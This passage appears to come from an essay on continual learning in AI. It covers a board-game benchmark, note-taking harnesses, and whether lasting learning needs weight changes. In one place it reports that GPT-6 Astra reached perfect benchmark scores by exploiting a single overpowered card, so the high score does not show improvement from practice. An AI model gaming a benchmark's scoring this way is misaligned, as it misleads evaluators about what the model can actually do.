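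Continual learning is also central to research at the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a transcript attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and described in EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

A direct test gave the critics some support. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex and fairly obscure board game and take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. By October GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it was exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Finding such a card is a real discovery,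 but a high score is evidence of learning from practice only if later attempts go better than earlier ones.

The opposing view is that notes, programs and search can provide lasting learning without any change to the weights. Storage is not the obstacle, because a model that can read a million tokens at once has room for 500 tokens of notes on every hour of a 2,000-hour working year. Several of the failures also look fixable. Better search would have helped a great deal in one of Lenton and colleagues' experiments, where GLM had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle but received the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. Its harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle came next.

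Better search can't explain the results on unseen rules as easily, because there were no notes about those rules to find. A system could improve only by becoming better at solving puzzles in general. The history of narrow systems suggests that some skills are hard to store except in weights. For example, nobody knows how to turn what AlphaZero's chess network does into written advice that would let a beginner play as well as it does.

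Lasting learning also matters more when a task takes longer to learn. Astra could work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than people need, and then forget it. Spending ten minutes relearning a weekly task adds up to less than nine hours a year. But a system that forgets between sessions will never do well at a task that takes three months to learn, as the unwritten habits of a workplace might. A system without lasting learning could be very general over short tasks and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

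The two routes can also work together. An agent that can write programs can write one that collects examples and trains a model, and keep that model as a new module. Lenton and colleagues expect harnesses to develop in roughly this direction, serving less to store a system's knowledge and more to train the model inside. Engineers would still have built the organisation, as premise 4 requires, but its main job would be to give the system abilities that its original parts lacked. That goes beyond what is missing according to premise 3.
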